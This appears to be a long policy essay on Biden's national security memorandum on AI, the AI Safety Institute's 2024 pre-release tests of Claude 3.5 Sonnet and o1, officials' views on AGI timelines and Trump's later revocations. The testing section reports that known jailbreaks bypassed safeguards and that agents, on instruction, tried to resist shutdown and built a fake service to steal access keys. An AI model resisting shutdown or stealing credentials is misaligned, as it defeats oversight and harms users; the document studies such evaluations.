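| April 17, 2026 | 540 | White House science, security and pandemic offices | Issue guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

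Only the first two deadlines fell within Biden's term, and neither concerned the testing of frontier models. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after the inauguration, and every deadline in section 3.3 came at least a month into the new term. Vivek Chilukuri, who directed the technology program at CNAS, warned that meeting these later deadlines would depend on the next administration.

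A new president would have inherited these tasks whoever won the election, so their late deadlines are poor evidence that Biden's staff were trying to constrain Trump. CSIS thought Kamala Harris would probably continue most of Biden's AI policies, while Trump might depart from them sharply or cancel only certain provisions. Trump had called for doubling the country's electricity capacity to compete with China in AI, which fitted the memorandum's aims.

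Shaw noted in January 2025 that Trump could abandon the memorandum without rescinding it by informally telling agency heads to stop carrying it out. That might leave no public record, so NSM-25's formal survival until June 2026 does not show that agencies were still following it. By then even the 540-day deadline had passed, though some annual reports were due for at least five years.

When Trump rescinded the memorandum, the White House called it "outdated" and complained of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Of these complaints, only the word "outdated" might involve a forecast of AI progress. The complaint about vendors fits the text poorly, because Biden had told the working group on procurement to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive. In Nguyen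 and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found that the two presidents' memoranda showed more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies.

### Rapid progress, but no forecast of takeoff

The memorandum's main statement about the future of AI is in section 1(e). It attributes recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, greater industry spending and larger training datasets. It states that these drivers "show little sign of abating" and that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The memorandum does not mention AGI, give a date for human-level AI or estimate how fast progress will be.

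An official could agree with section 1(e) without expecting a fast takeoff. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better algorithms double the effective power of a given amount of computing every year and that companies also double the amount they use. The effective computing power of the largest training run would then quadruple each year. After five years it would have grown 1,024-fold, but the yearly growth rate would not have changed. In a fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, that rate would rise steeply because AI would be producing the improvements. Section 1(e) does not list AI's own research among the drivers of AI progress.

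Withers read the passage as a warning to prepare for dramatic advances. He expected that by 2030 companies could train frontier models with at least 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. That is growth of about 3.7 times a year over the seven years from GPT-4's release in 2023. The forecast covers only the computing power used to train a model, not how capable the model will be or whether it will speed up later research.

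The memorandum's fourth test, which was new since the 2023 order, comes closest to addressing recursive self-improvement. It covers whether a model can automate the development of other dangerous models. But a model could do this without being able to improve itself. For example, an AI agent might download a free model, train it to write malicious software and put it online. The new model would be dangerous, but it could easily be less capable than the agent that made it. Recursive self-improvement would require the new model to be better at AI research than its maker.

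The clause is still relevant to takeoff, because a model that can train other models without help has one of the abilities that recursive self-improvement requires. The institute now had instructions to test for that ability, but this does not show how likely officials thought recursive self-improvement was. Testing two models for one more capability takes little extra work, so a government might do it even if it thought the danger was remote.

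Sullivan came closer to discussing takeoff in his speech. He described a range of expert opinion, with some experts at one end expecting AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and thinking this could happen "well within this decade". Experts at the other end thought progress had plateaued or soon would, and that most of the remaining work lay in applying existing AI. Sullivan didn't say which group he believed. He called the uncertainty unprecedented and said his job was to have the government ready for every scenario.

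The memorandum includes measures suited to different rates of AI progress. Building data centers and testing models for autonomy would be most useful if progress accelerated, while reforming how the Pentagon buys software would be worthwhile even if AI never improved again. The drafters could include all of these without agreeing on a forecast, so readers cannot infer their forecast from the list.

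The reporting schedule is slightly better evidence of what the drafters expected. The institute had nine months to send the president its first report on test results and then had to report at least once a year. That would be far too slow for a takeoff lasting months, and an official who was confident of one would presumably have wanted more frequent reports. However, the schedule set only a minimum, and the institute also had to pass on its test results separately. The schedule still makes it unlikely that the drafters treated an imminent fast takeoff as their main scenario, but it is weaker evidence on whether some of them considered it possible.

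The memorandum was clearer about whether one country would pull permanently ahead. It said competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more than American developers could match without government support. That describes a lead the United States could lose, which doesn't fit a belief that whoever reached some level of AI first would automatically keep the advantage. But someone who expected a decisive winner might also have been anxious to protect a lead in the meantime.

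The memorandum also has a classified annex. An official told reporters that it "primarily addresses adversary threats", and the public text describes it as covering issues such as adversaries' use of AI. The annex also contained orders, since agencies had to report on their tasks under both the annex and the public text. Outsiders cannot tell whether it included estimates of when rivals might reach AGI, or officials' views on what would happen afterwards. One can conclude from the public text only that Biden's officials expected substantial progress and took no public position on takeoff.

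### Keeping the lead: chips, power, people and secrets

Large parts of the memorandum concerned competition with other countries. It never named China, but officials did when explaining it. One told reporters on the background call that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". The *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) said that leadership in the most advanced models would be vital to national security in the coming years.

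The memorandum imposed no new export controls on chips. An official on the call said it emphasized keeping the existing controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and adapting them as buyers found ways around them. Biden wanted the United States to keep designing the best AI chips and building the most advanced data centers. He also told the National Science Foundation to use an existing pilot program to give universities and small research groups access to computing power they could not afford.

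Data centers also need electricity, and Sullivan said the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" within a few years. CSIS compared this with total American generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts; 300 gigawatts would be almost a quarter of that. Sullivan's call for so much power is good evidence that he took continued growth in AI seriously. It doesn't show whether he expected a takeoff, since ordinary growth in the use of AI would also require a great deal of power.

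The memorandum did much less than Sullivan's figure might suggest. Biden told the White House chief of staff to "coordinate" efforts to speed up permits and approvals. CSIS read that word as an admission that Congress and the states held most of the relevant powers, although giving the job to the chief of staff showed that the White House considered it urgent. Janet Egan of CNAS warned that delays in permits and power supply were already pushing investment towards the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so companies might train more of the best models abroad.

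Biden also declared it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States. He gave officials 90 days to meet about faster visa processing for people working with sensitive technologies. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the existing barriers to skilled immigration America's biggest "own-goal" in the AI competition. His colleague Constanza Vidal Bustamante agreed that the country urgently needed foreign talent, but noted that the passage offered little to American workers, which she thought would provoke opposition in both parties.

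A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the weights of the best models. The memorandum calls weights, and any other information that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to reproduce, "critical technical artifacts." Egan welcomed this category because it covers secrets such as algorithms as well as weights. She doubted that commercial data centers could keep out skilled foreign intelligence services without more government help.

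Biden told intelligence officials to list the weak points in the AI supply chain within 180 days. The committee that reviews foreign investments would consider whether a deal gave foreigners access to secrets about how AI is trained. Sullivan and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) both said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority. The public text only orders a review of intelligence priorities and recommendations for changing them. The classified annex may have gone further, or Sullivan may have been describing the result he expected from the review.

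### Getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies

Sullivan worried that the United States could "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". Biden therefore told national security agencies to hire more AI specialists, share computing resources and make it easier for companies new to government contracting to compete for work. The working group on procurement had until May 22, 2025, to recommend changes to the rules.

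Using rough figures, Scharre wrote that the American lead would matter little if the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI. The comparison also depends on how quickly China's military adopts Chinese AI, which Scharre did not estimate. CSIS supported the reforms but pointed out that officials had long known about these barriers and that agencies had struggled to remove them.

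An accompanying document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), limited how agencies could use AI. It required them to keep humans involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could not use AI to make the final decision on an asylum claim or to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For other "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, agencies had 180 days to begin assessing risks, testing systems in realistic conditions and training their operators.

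Officials argued that these limits would speed up adoption. Sullivan compared them to railroad safety standards, which had allowed trains to run faster. CSIS found the argument plausible for a large bureaucracy, where employees may avoid a new tool because they fear breaking a rule they don't know about. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses if, for example, following them would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days.

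### Where the experts disagreed

Most experts welcomed the memorandum, but they disagreed about whether voluntary testing was enough. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) praised the stronger role for the AI Safety Institute and urged the government to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements. On the background call, a reporter had asked whether the administration would make companies' promises more "ironclad". An official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

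Shaw thought Trump might keep most of the testing provisions because they were voluntary for companies, whereas Republicans had already promised to repeal the 2023 order, with its compulsory reports. He expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to be dropped first. The Future of Life Institute wanted rules that bound companies, but such rules might be less likely to last under a president who opposed regulation.

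They also disagreed about the memorandum's competitive tone. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, was pleased that Biden took the danger of losing the AI race seriously. The Future of Life Institute cautioned against a purely competitive approach and wanted the government to work with strategic competitors as well as allies. The memorandum left some room for this by giving the State Department 120 days to write an international strategy that included guidance on engaging with competitors. CSIS thought the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions might help diplomacy with China, since American and Chinese officials had probably discussed the subject in Geneva that May.

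Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, were more doubtful that the institute could do all this work. Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks with deadlines in the following year for which it was fully or partly responsible. The institute lacked significant funding and staff, and he found its division of labor with expert agencies such as the NSA unclear. Withers, at CNAS, stressed that Biden had ordered a lasting testing program, whereas the 2023 order had relied more on one-time reports. Shea-Blymyer's concern is more serious in practice because only Congress can appropriate money, so the memorandum could not increase the institute's small budget.

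Shea-Blymyer also worried that companies might complain to the institute when another agency stopped using their products. The text partly guards against this by making each agency responsible for judging the systems it uses. His concern about overlapping tests of dangerous capabilities was better founded, because the institute, the NSA and the Energy Department could all end up examining the same model.

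CSET and CNAS also differed over the memorandum's focus on frontier models. Scharre and Withers thought it was right to take the trend towards larger, more general models seriously. Sam Bresnick of CSET argued, in effect, that the military value of frontier models was still largely unproven. They might help commanders make decisions or organize supplies, he wrote, but the memorandum did not specify military applications and left out the smaller models that run on drones and other equipment. The more progress officials expected from frontier models, the more reason they had to focus on them rather than on the smaller models.

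The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was comfortable with the balance Biden struck in the memorandum. It approved of the measures on cybersecurity, espionage and skilled workers, and thought the memorandum tried to avoid overregulation and bureaucratic delay. Trump's White House later said the same memorandum burdened the adoption of AI.

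## November 2024 to January 2025: model tests and what Biden officials believed

Between Biden's memorandum of October 24, 2024, and Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, the AI Safety Institute published its first two model tests and a new draft of its guidance for developers. It ran both tests jointly with Britain's AI Safety Institute, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and the other on OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The tests measured what AI could do at the time, while the best evidence of what senior officials expected next comes from interviews, most of which they gave after leaving office.

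### How the institutes tested the models

Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes access for a limited period, and the institutes passed on their first findings before each model's release. They tested Sonnet's skill in biological research, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 for the same skills but did not test its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the British one did not publish its results on biology. For o1, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from other agencies also took part. Those from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

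Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the testers' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a line of code. The software ran the code on an isolated computer, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next step, until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the real test, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed faults that might limit the model's performance.

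The institutes compared each model with others already on the market, since a new model adds little danger if it can do no more than existing ones. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor from June 2024 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores in percent.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
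|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges solved | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| US: improving AI models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The American hacking test consisted of 40 challenges from public competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 18 of them, including every challenge that any comparison model solved and three on cryptography that no comparison model solved. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. o1's average success rate on a single attempt was 35 percent. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

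The British test was less favorable to o1, which solved 36 percent of the tasks suited to an "apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience). The upgraded Sonnet solved 46 percent.

The biology questions dealt with practical research, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, rather than weapons. Both models did worse than PhD-level experts on most of them. The models did much better on questions about genetic sequences when they could use software for analyzing DNA. With that software, Sonnet did better than the experts and o1 came close to them. Multiple-choice questions probably made the models look more capable than they were, because o1 usually scored lower when it had to write its own answer. However, some of its wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the correct length was 379.

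NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, bypassed the model's safeguards in most cases. The British testers also routinely bypassed them. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

### How reliable the scores were

Many of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. On the AI-development tasks, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57.3 and its predecessor 46.2 (the summary of the results gives 48). The standard errors, which measure how much an average might vary with a different choice of tasks, were 7.3 and 5.3. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(7.3² + 5.3²), or about 9.0. The gap of 11.1 points is only about 1.2 times that, and researchers usually look for a ratio of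 about two, so the institutes reported no statistically significant improvement.

The same model's scores also changed between the two tests. Sonnet's predecessor averaged 46 on the AI-development tasks in the first test but 30 in the second, for which the American institute had changed the number and length of attempts. The upgraded Sonnet's score on the apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 36 percent to 46 percent. A ten-point difference could therefore come from how the institutes ran a test rather than from a better model.

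Other limits probably made the models look weaker than they were. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults, but a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a person's labor would have cost, but a determined attacker could pay for more attempts. The institutes warned that their results did not show whether either model was safe to release.

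### AI doing AI research

Both tests included a modest measure of whether AI could do AI research. The American institute took nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection of machine-learning problems. In one, the agent had to train a program to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs, and in another it had to make a language model run faster. A score of 0 meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100 usually meant matching the best human result on a public leaderboard. o1 averaged 48 on a single attempt and 81 when the institute counted only the best of ten attempts at each task. The higher figure is relevant to AI research because a developer can often run many attempts and keep the best.

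The British institute also set longer tasks, and the models did much worse on them. In the first test, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts to repair a faulty training run, which takes an expert one to two hours. It never wrote an efficient program for removing duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, a six-hour job for an expert. The testers noticed that it did not try its programs on a small part of the data first. o1 failed every attempt at the same task.

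All these tasks came with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They did not require a model to choose a research question, invent a new method or decide which experiments should get scarce computing power. Neither test measured how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies, which matters most for recursive self-improvement. US AISI and UK AISI suggested that future work monitor how people used AI for software development in practice. The low scores on long tasks show that these models could not have driven a takeoff by themselves, but they are little help in predicting when later models might.

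The institutes gave two reasons for testing models' ability to do AI development. First, a model that could not help with a cyberattack might still help someone build another model that could, a concern also raised in the memorandum. Second, measuring this ability would help people understand AI progress and its risks in general. The Biden order had not listed the ability among the dangers, but the institute's staff evidently thought it worth tracking by late 2024. This does not show how fast they expected it to improve.

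### Whether the tests met the memorandum's requirement

Under the memorandum, the institute had until April 22, 2025 to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It had published the results of two tests by December 18, 2024. But Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the institute cannot have run that test in response to it. The o1 test could have been a response, since OpenAI released the model six weeks after the signing. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions the memorandum.

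The tests also covered only part of what the memorandum asked for. Both dealt with hacking, and the biology questions tested skills needed to make a biological weapon. The published results include no tests on chemical weapons. The institutes examined whether a model could improve other AI models, but not whether it could deploy them without human help.

The memorandum also covered malicious behavior without human direction, and two British tasks in the o1 test came closest to this. In "Avoid Shutdown", the agent had to ensure that a program would write a certain value to a file after testers had shut the agent down, while an adversary tried to prevent it. o1 succeeded in 11 percent of attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21 percent. The other task was to build a fake version of Anthropic's service that would steal users' access keys. o1 succeeded in 30 percent of attempts and Sonnet in 60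 percent. The testers had told the models to do these things, so the results measure ability and not any inclination to do them unprompted.

On a strict reading, the institute had carried out at most one of its two tests, and only partly. It still had four months left, and the memorandum required it only to "pursue" the tests. The results suggest that it could have finished the task if it had kept its staff and the companies' cooperation.

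### The January 2025 guidance on misuse

The institute released the second draft of its guidance on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It invited comments until March 15 (NIST, 2025), so Trump's officials would decide on any final version. The memorandum had called for such guidance by April 22.

The draft guidance, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was voluntary. Its seven objectives were for developers to identify how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, reduce it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did all this. The draft also advised cloud providers, sites that host models, app stores and outside evaluators. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed this wider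 coverage and the added detail on timelines across a model's life.

The guidance dealt with marginal risk, the additional danger that a particular model creates. In a hypothetical case, if a group has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon with existing tools and a 3 percent chance with a new model's help, the model's marginal risk is one percentage point. This approach doesn't count a model as dangerous for providing information that anyone can find in a textbook. But if developers compare each new model only with the one before it, ten successive models could each add one point, raising the chance from 2 percent to 12 percent without any of them looking especially dangerous.

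The draft's advice covered deliberate misuse of AI and left out accidental harm, including AI that escapes its operators' control. It did not forecast AI progress. It described the abilities that make misuse possible as hard to predict, because more data or computing power often improves a model but has an uncertain effect on any particular ability. It also described safeguards as often "brittle", which fits the results for Sonnet. If abilities are this hard to predict, there is a case for testing every major model regardless of how near AGI is.

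### What Sullivan said in office

With three days left as national security adviser, Jake Sullivan called the news site Axios with a warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarized him as saying that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States won the AI race. This was more urgent than his October 2024 speech, which described the range of expert opinion without taking a side. But the wording is the reporters', so it is poor evidence of exactly what Sullivan predicted.

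The column quotes Sullivan mostly on the consequences of AI. He said that if the United States got AI wrong, the results could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", including the spread of very powerful weapons, large job losses and a flood of misinformation. AI well short of AGI could cause all three. He said he was not an "AI doomer" and thought the country could seize AI's opportunities if it managed the risks. The column reports his view that progress routinely exceeded projections, but it gives no date for AGI and does not describe AI improving itself.

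Axios also reported that other senior Biden officials, speaking privately, worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs but said bluntly that every move was meant to keep China from winning. Sullivan nevertheless thought Trump should try to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a global framework for AI. If the account is accurate, Biden's officials had much the same top priority that Trump's would have, though it does not show how quickly they expected AI to advance.

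### What Buchanan and Sullivan said afterwards

Ben Buchanan made a more specific forecast in March 2025, less than two months after leaving his post as Biden's AI adviser. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that something like AGI was quite likely during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* described his view a little more loosely, saying he thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. He had left government so recently that he probably thought much the same in office, but it is less certain that his colleagues agreed.

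Some critics thought the interview made AGI sound too certain. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously when it came, but he thought Klein was far too sure that it was imminent and saw almost no chance of it within two to three years. His objection applied mainly to Klein's timeline, since Buchanan's forecast ran for almost four years and left some room for delay.

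Models have become far more capable since then, which makes Marcus's confidence harder to defend. But as of December 2026, neither forecast period has ended. Marcus's two years end in March 2027 and his three years in March 2028, while Buchanan's period ends in January 2029. The two men could also disagree about what counts as AGI.

In the summer of 2025, about a week after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility" (*Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). He said that he had taken this possibility very seriously as national security adviser and that governments should plan for it. But he did not think it was certain to happen by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because some very able people expected it soon and others saw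 obstacles that could take a long time to overcome.

In office, Sullivan had met the heads of the frontier developers, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were skeptical about AI. He had also asked the national security agencies what they were doing to adopt it. He described this review as an effort to use available AI, not to prepare for AGI.

He was less comfortable with the idea of takeoff. He said he struggled to grasp concepts such as recursive self-improvement leading to "a nation of geniuses in a data center". He preferred to divide AI's effects into security, the economy and society, and look for specific risks and opportunities in each. Existential questions were a fourth category, which he considered too "imponderable" for now.

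But he did not dismiss them. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion. He shared it widely and asked technologists whether it was realistic. Some told him it was entirely credible, while others were more doubtful. The scenario came out in April 2025, so his interest in it does not show what he believed while preparing the memorandum.

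The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that dealing with ordinary problems first makes sense only if there is enough time. Sullivan answered that working on problems such as AI-assisted hacking would give governments better tools and more experience, even if *AI 2027* turned out to be right. His argument is persuasive for measures that help whether or not the forecast is right, such as testing models for hacking skills. It is less so for a takeoff lasting months, which could be over before Congress or the agencies had applied what they had learned. Labenz thought the usual policy tools would be of little use in the most extreme scenarios.

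### Whether short timelines drove policy

In late 2025 Buchanan defended the Biden administration's chip controls on grounds that did not depend on his forecast. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, another podcast interview, he said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials had justified them by citing other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. He called the controls "a robustly good action", meaning they were worthwhile whether or not AGI was near.

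The two statements are compatible, because a government that sees enough military value in denying chips to a rival will do so whatever it expects from AI.

Beliefs about AI still influenced which policies officials worked on and how hard they pushed for them. Buchanan said that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine progress in AI. They based this on "scaling laws", described in a 2020 paper, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. The results of OpenAI's GPT-3 the same year strengthened their confidence. They spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls adopted, before ChatGPT drew wide public interest to AI.

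Buchanan had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should pay more attention to computing power in its competition with China. But believing that computing power mattered did not commit him to a date for AGI or to a fast takeoff.

Officials who agreed on the direction of policy could also disagree about how far to go. Buchanan described his position on the controls as "maximalist" and said Sullivan had to balance concerns that Buchanan did not. The final policy was a compromise, so its strength is a poor measure of what either man expected from AI.

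Data centers in the Persian Gulf were another issue on which people could reach the same policy for different reasons. Labenz worried that a very large data center in Saudi Arabia might one day host a self-improving AI outside American control. Sullivan strongly agreed that companies should train their leading models in the United States, but he had already given a different reason, one that applies even if AI never reaches human level. He said that the country had once depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for computing power.

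Both men may have simplified their past reasoning. By late 2025 Buchanan was defending the controls to an audience that included people who doubted AGI was near, so he had reason to stress arguments that did not depend on it. The government publicly made the same military case in October 2022, which supports his account but does not prove it, because officials would have chosen arguments likely to convince companies and allies even if they privately cared more about AGI.

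On balance, the evidence suggests that Biden's officials took short timelines seriously but mostly chose policies they could defend even if timelines proved longer. The memorandum included no measures that would make sense only if AGI were imminent, such as a plan for the government to take over the leading laboratories or stop a training run. Its tests, security measures and efforts to speed up adoption were useful for the AI that already existed. Trump's officials could therefore keep or drop any of these policies without first deciding whether Buchanan's forecast was right.

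## January to May 2025: revocation, the Paris speech and departures from the institute

Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Over the next four months, his advisers reviewed what agencies had done under it, and the director of the AI Safety Institute left. Vice President JD Vance also told a summit in Paris during this period that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Biden's national security memorandum stayed in force throughout.

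### The two January orders

Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order. Others on the list dealt with subjects as different as COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. The White House gave no reason that applied specifically to AI.

The main effect for developers was that Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to collect reports on their largest models. The permanent system of quarterly reports was still a proposal. Commerce could still demand information under the Defense Production Act through a separate delegation, so a later president could restart the reports without a new law. The AI Safety Institute also remained in place, since the Biden order had never mentioned it.

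Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made it national policy to keep and extend the country's dominance in AI, for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing". It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not mention AGI, the speed of progress or any danger from AI, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of the Biden order.

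The opening section states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but none of the later sections revokes anything. In section 5, Trump told his science adviser, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser (David Sacks) and his national security adviser to review everything the government had done under the Biden order and identify any action that might be an obstacle to American dominance. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. If that took time, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The same three advisers had 180 days, until July 22, to write an action plan.

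Officials conducting the review therefore judged a policy by whether it slowed American companies down, not by whether the danger it addressed was real. An official who expected AGI within two years could still have rejected a reporting rule because it slowed those companies down.

The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days, until March 24, to revise two Biden memoranda on how civilian agencies use and buy AI. The office issued replacements on April 3. They were among the few early results of the order that the public could read, and changed policy less than Trump's language suggested. Joshua Geltzer, the former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, found "a lot of continuity" in them, he said on the Just Security podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*. Agencies still had to test AI before deploying it and take extra care with "high-impact" uses. The new versions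 put less emphasis on equity and diversity and more on reducing bureaucracy.

Trump's officials rewrote the rules and chose to keep the testing, which fits a change in priorities. But the rules deal with whether a tool works well enough for an agency to rely on it, which would also matter to someone who expected no further progress in AI.

### What happened to the national security memorandum

Trump did not include NSM-25 in his January list of revoked Biden actions. A separate review by the national security adviser, due by March 6, was to examine Biden's memoranda for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". On March 14, Trump's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) revoked 18 more of Biden's actions, including two national security memoranda, NSM-3 on the foreign policy workforce and NSM-18 on arms sales. It did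 not revoke NSM-25.

The omission of NSM-25 in March is slightly better evidence than its omission in January that someone chose to keep it, because the adviser should have reviewed it by then. But his recommendations are not public. He may have wanted to keep the memorandum, or to leave it in place until a replacement was ready.

The January 23 order probably covered NSM-25 too. According to its text, the memorandum fulfills a directive in section 4.8 of the Biden order, so it was arguably an action taken under that order. Geltzer presumed that the review included it. However, section 5 of the January 23 order told agency heads to change only the actions of their own agencies, and an agency head cannot rescind a president's memorandum. The review could therefore have stopped much of the work under NSM-25 while leaving the memorandum in force.

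In April the podcast's host, Brianna Rosen, said the memorandum was "still in place for now". The budget office's new rules exempted national security systems, so the memorandum continued to govern those. Geltzer said observers would have to wait and see how the review and the action plan would affect the memorandum.

No published order revoked, replaced or amended NSM-25 in 2025. Trump replaced it in June 2026 and also rescinded what the White House called its "associated guidance".

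### Which deadlines the agencies met

Little is publicly known about which of the memorandum's tasks agencies were still carrying out. The first deadline after the inauguration, January 22, was for a review of intelligence priorities. Shaw expected Biden's staff to finish it before they left, but the government did not have to publish the result. The NSA and the Energy Department had until February 21 to work on largely classified tests, and the memorandum did not require them to announce when they were ready.

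The institute's April 22 deadlines are easier to check. Its two published tests covered only part of what the memorandum asked for, but it did not have to publish its findings, so it could have tested more models without outsiders knowing. The clearest sign of a missed deadline is that it also had to issue guidance for developers by that date but did not publish a final version of its January draft in time.

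The guidance could have missed its deadline regardless of what officials expected from AI. The institute had lost its director, its employees feared for their jobs, and the White House was reviewing the policies it worked under. Any of these could have caused the delay.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance gave the new administration's first major international speech on AI on February 11, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He noted that the first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety, and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He argued that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in the Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

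He set out four priorities, as summarized in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025):

- make American AI the standard for the rest of the world;
- avoid excessive regulation;
- keep ideological bias out of AI;
- ensure that growth from AI benefits workers.

Vance argued that restricting AI's development would unfairly help the companies already in the market and paralyze "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", according to quotations carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. The first argument was already familiar on the American right. Shaw had noted in January that some conservatives suspected large technology companies of using safety concerns to hold back competitors.

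This suspicion is reasonable where rules impose high fixed costs, because a large company can spread them over more sales. It is less convincing as an objection to Biden's measures, because Commerce had expected the reports it proposed to take up little time at a few large developers, and the institute's testing was voluntary. But Vance was speaking in Europe, where the EU's AI Act imposed much broader duties, and he urged other governments at the summit to deregulate.

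The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, as Adamson and Madhani of the Associated Press reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025).

### What the speech implied about the speed of progress

When Vance spoke of AI taking off, he meant ordinary commercial growth. He did not give a timeline for AGI or discuss AI improving itself. According to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), he said excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said AI could not take off unless the world built enough energy infrastructure. People who expect a fast takeoff could accept this physical limit on growth but disagree about how soon it would matter.

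Vance compared AI with the steam engine to show how important AI would be. He talked about a new industrial revolution without estimating how long it would last, so it is hard to tell what the comparison implies about the speed of AI's effects. Taken literally, it would suggest that they will be slow, because steam power took generations to spread through the economy.

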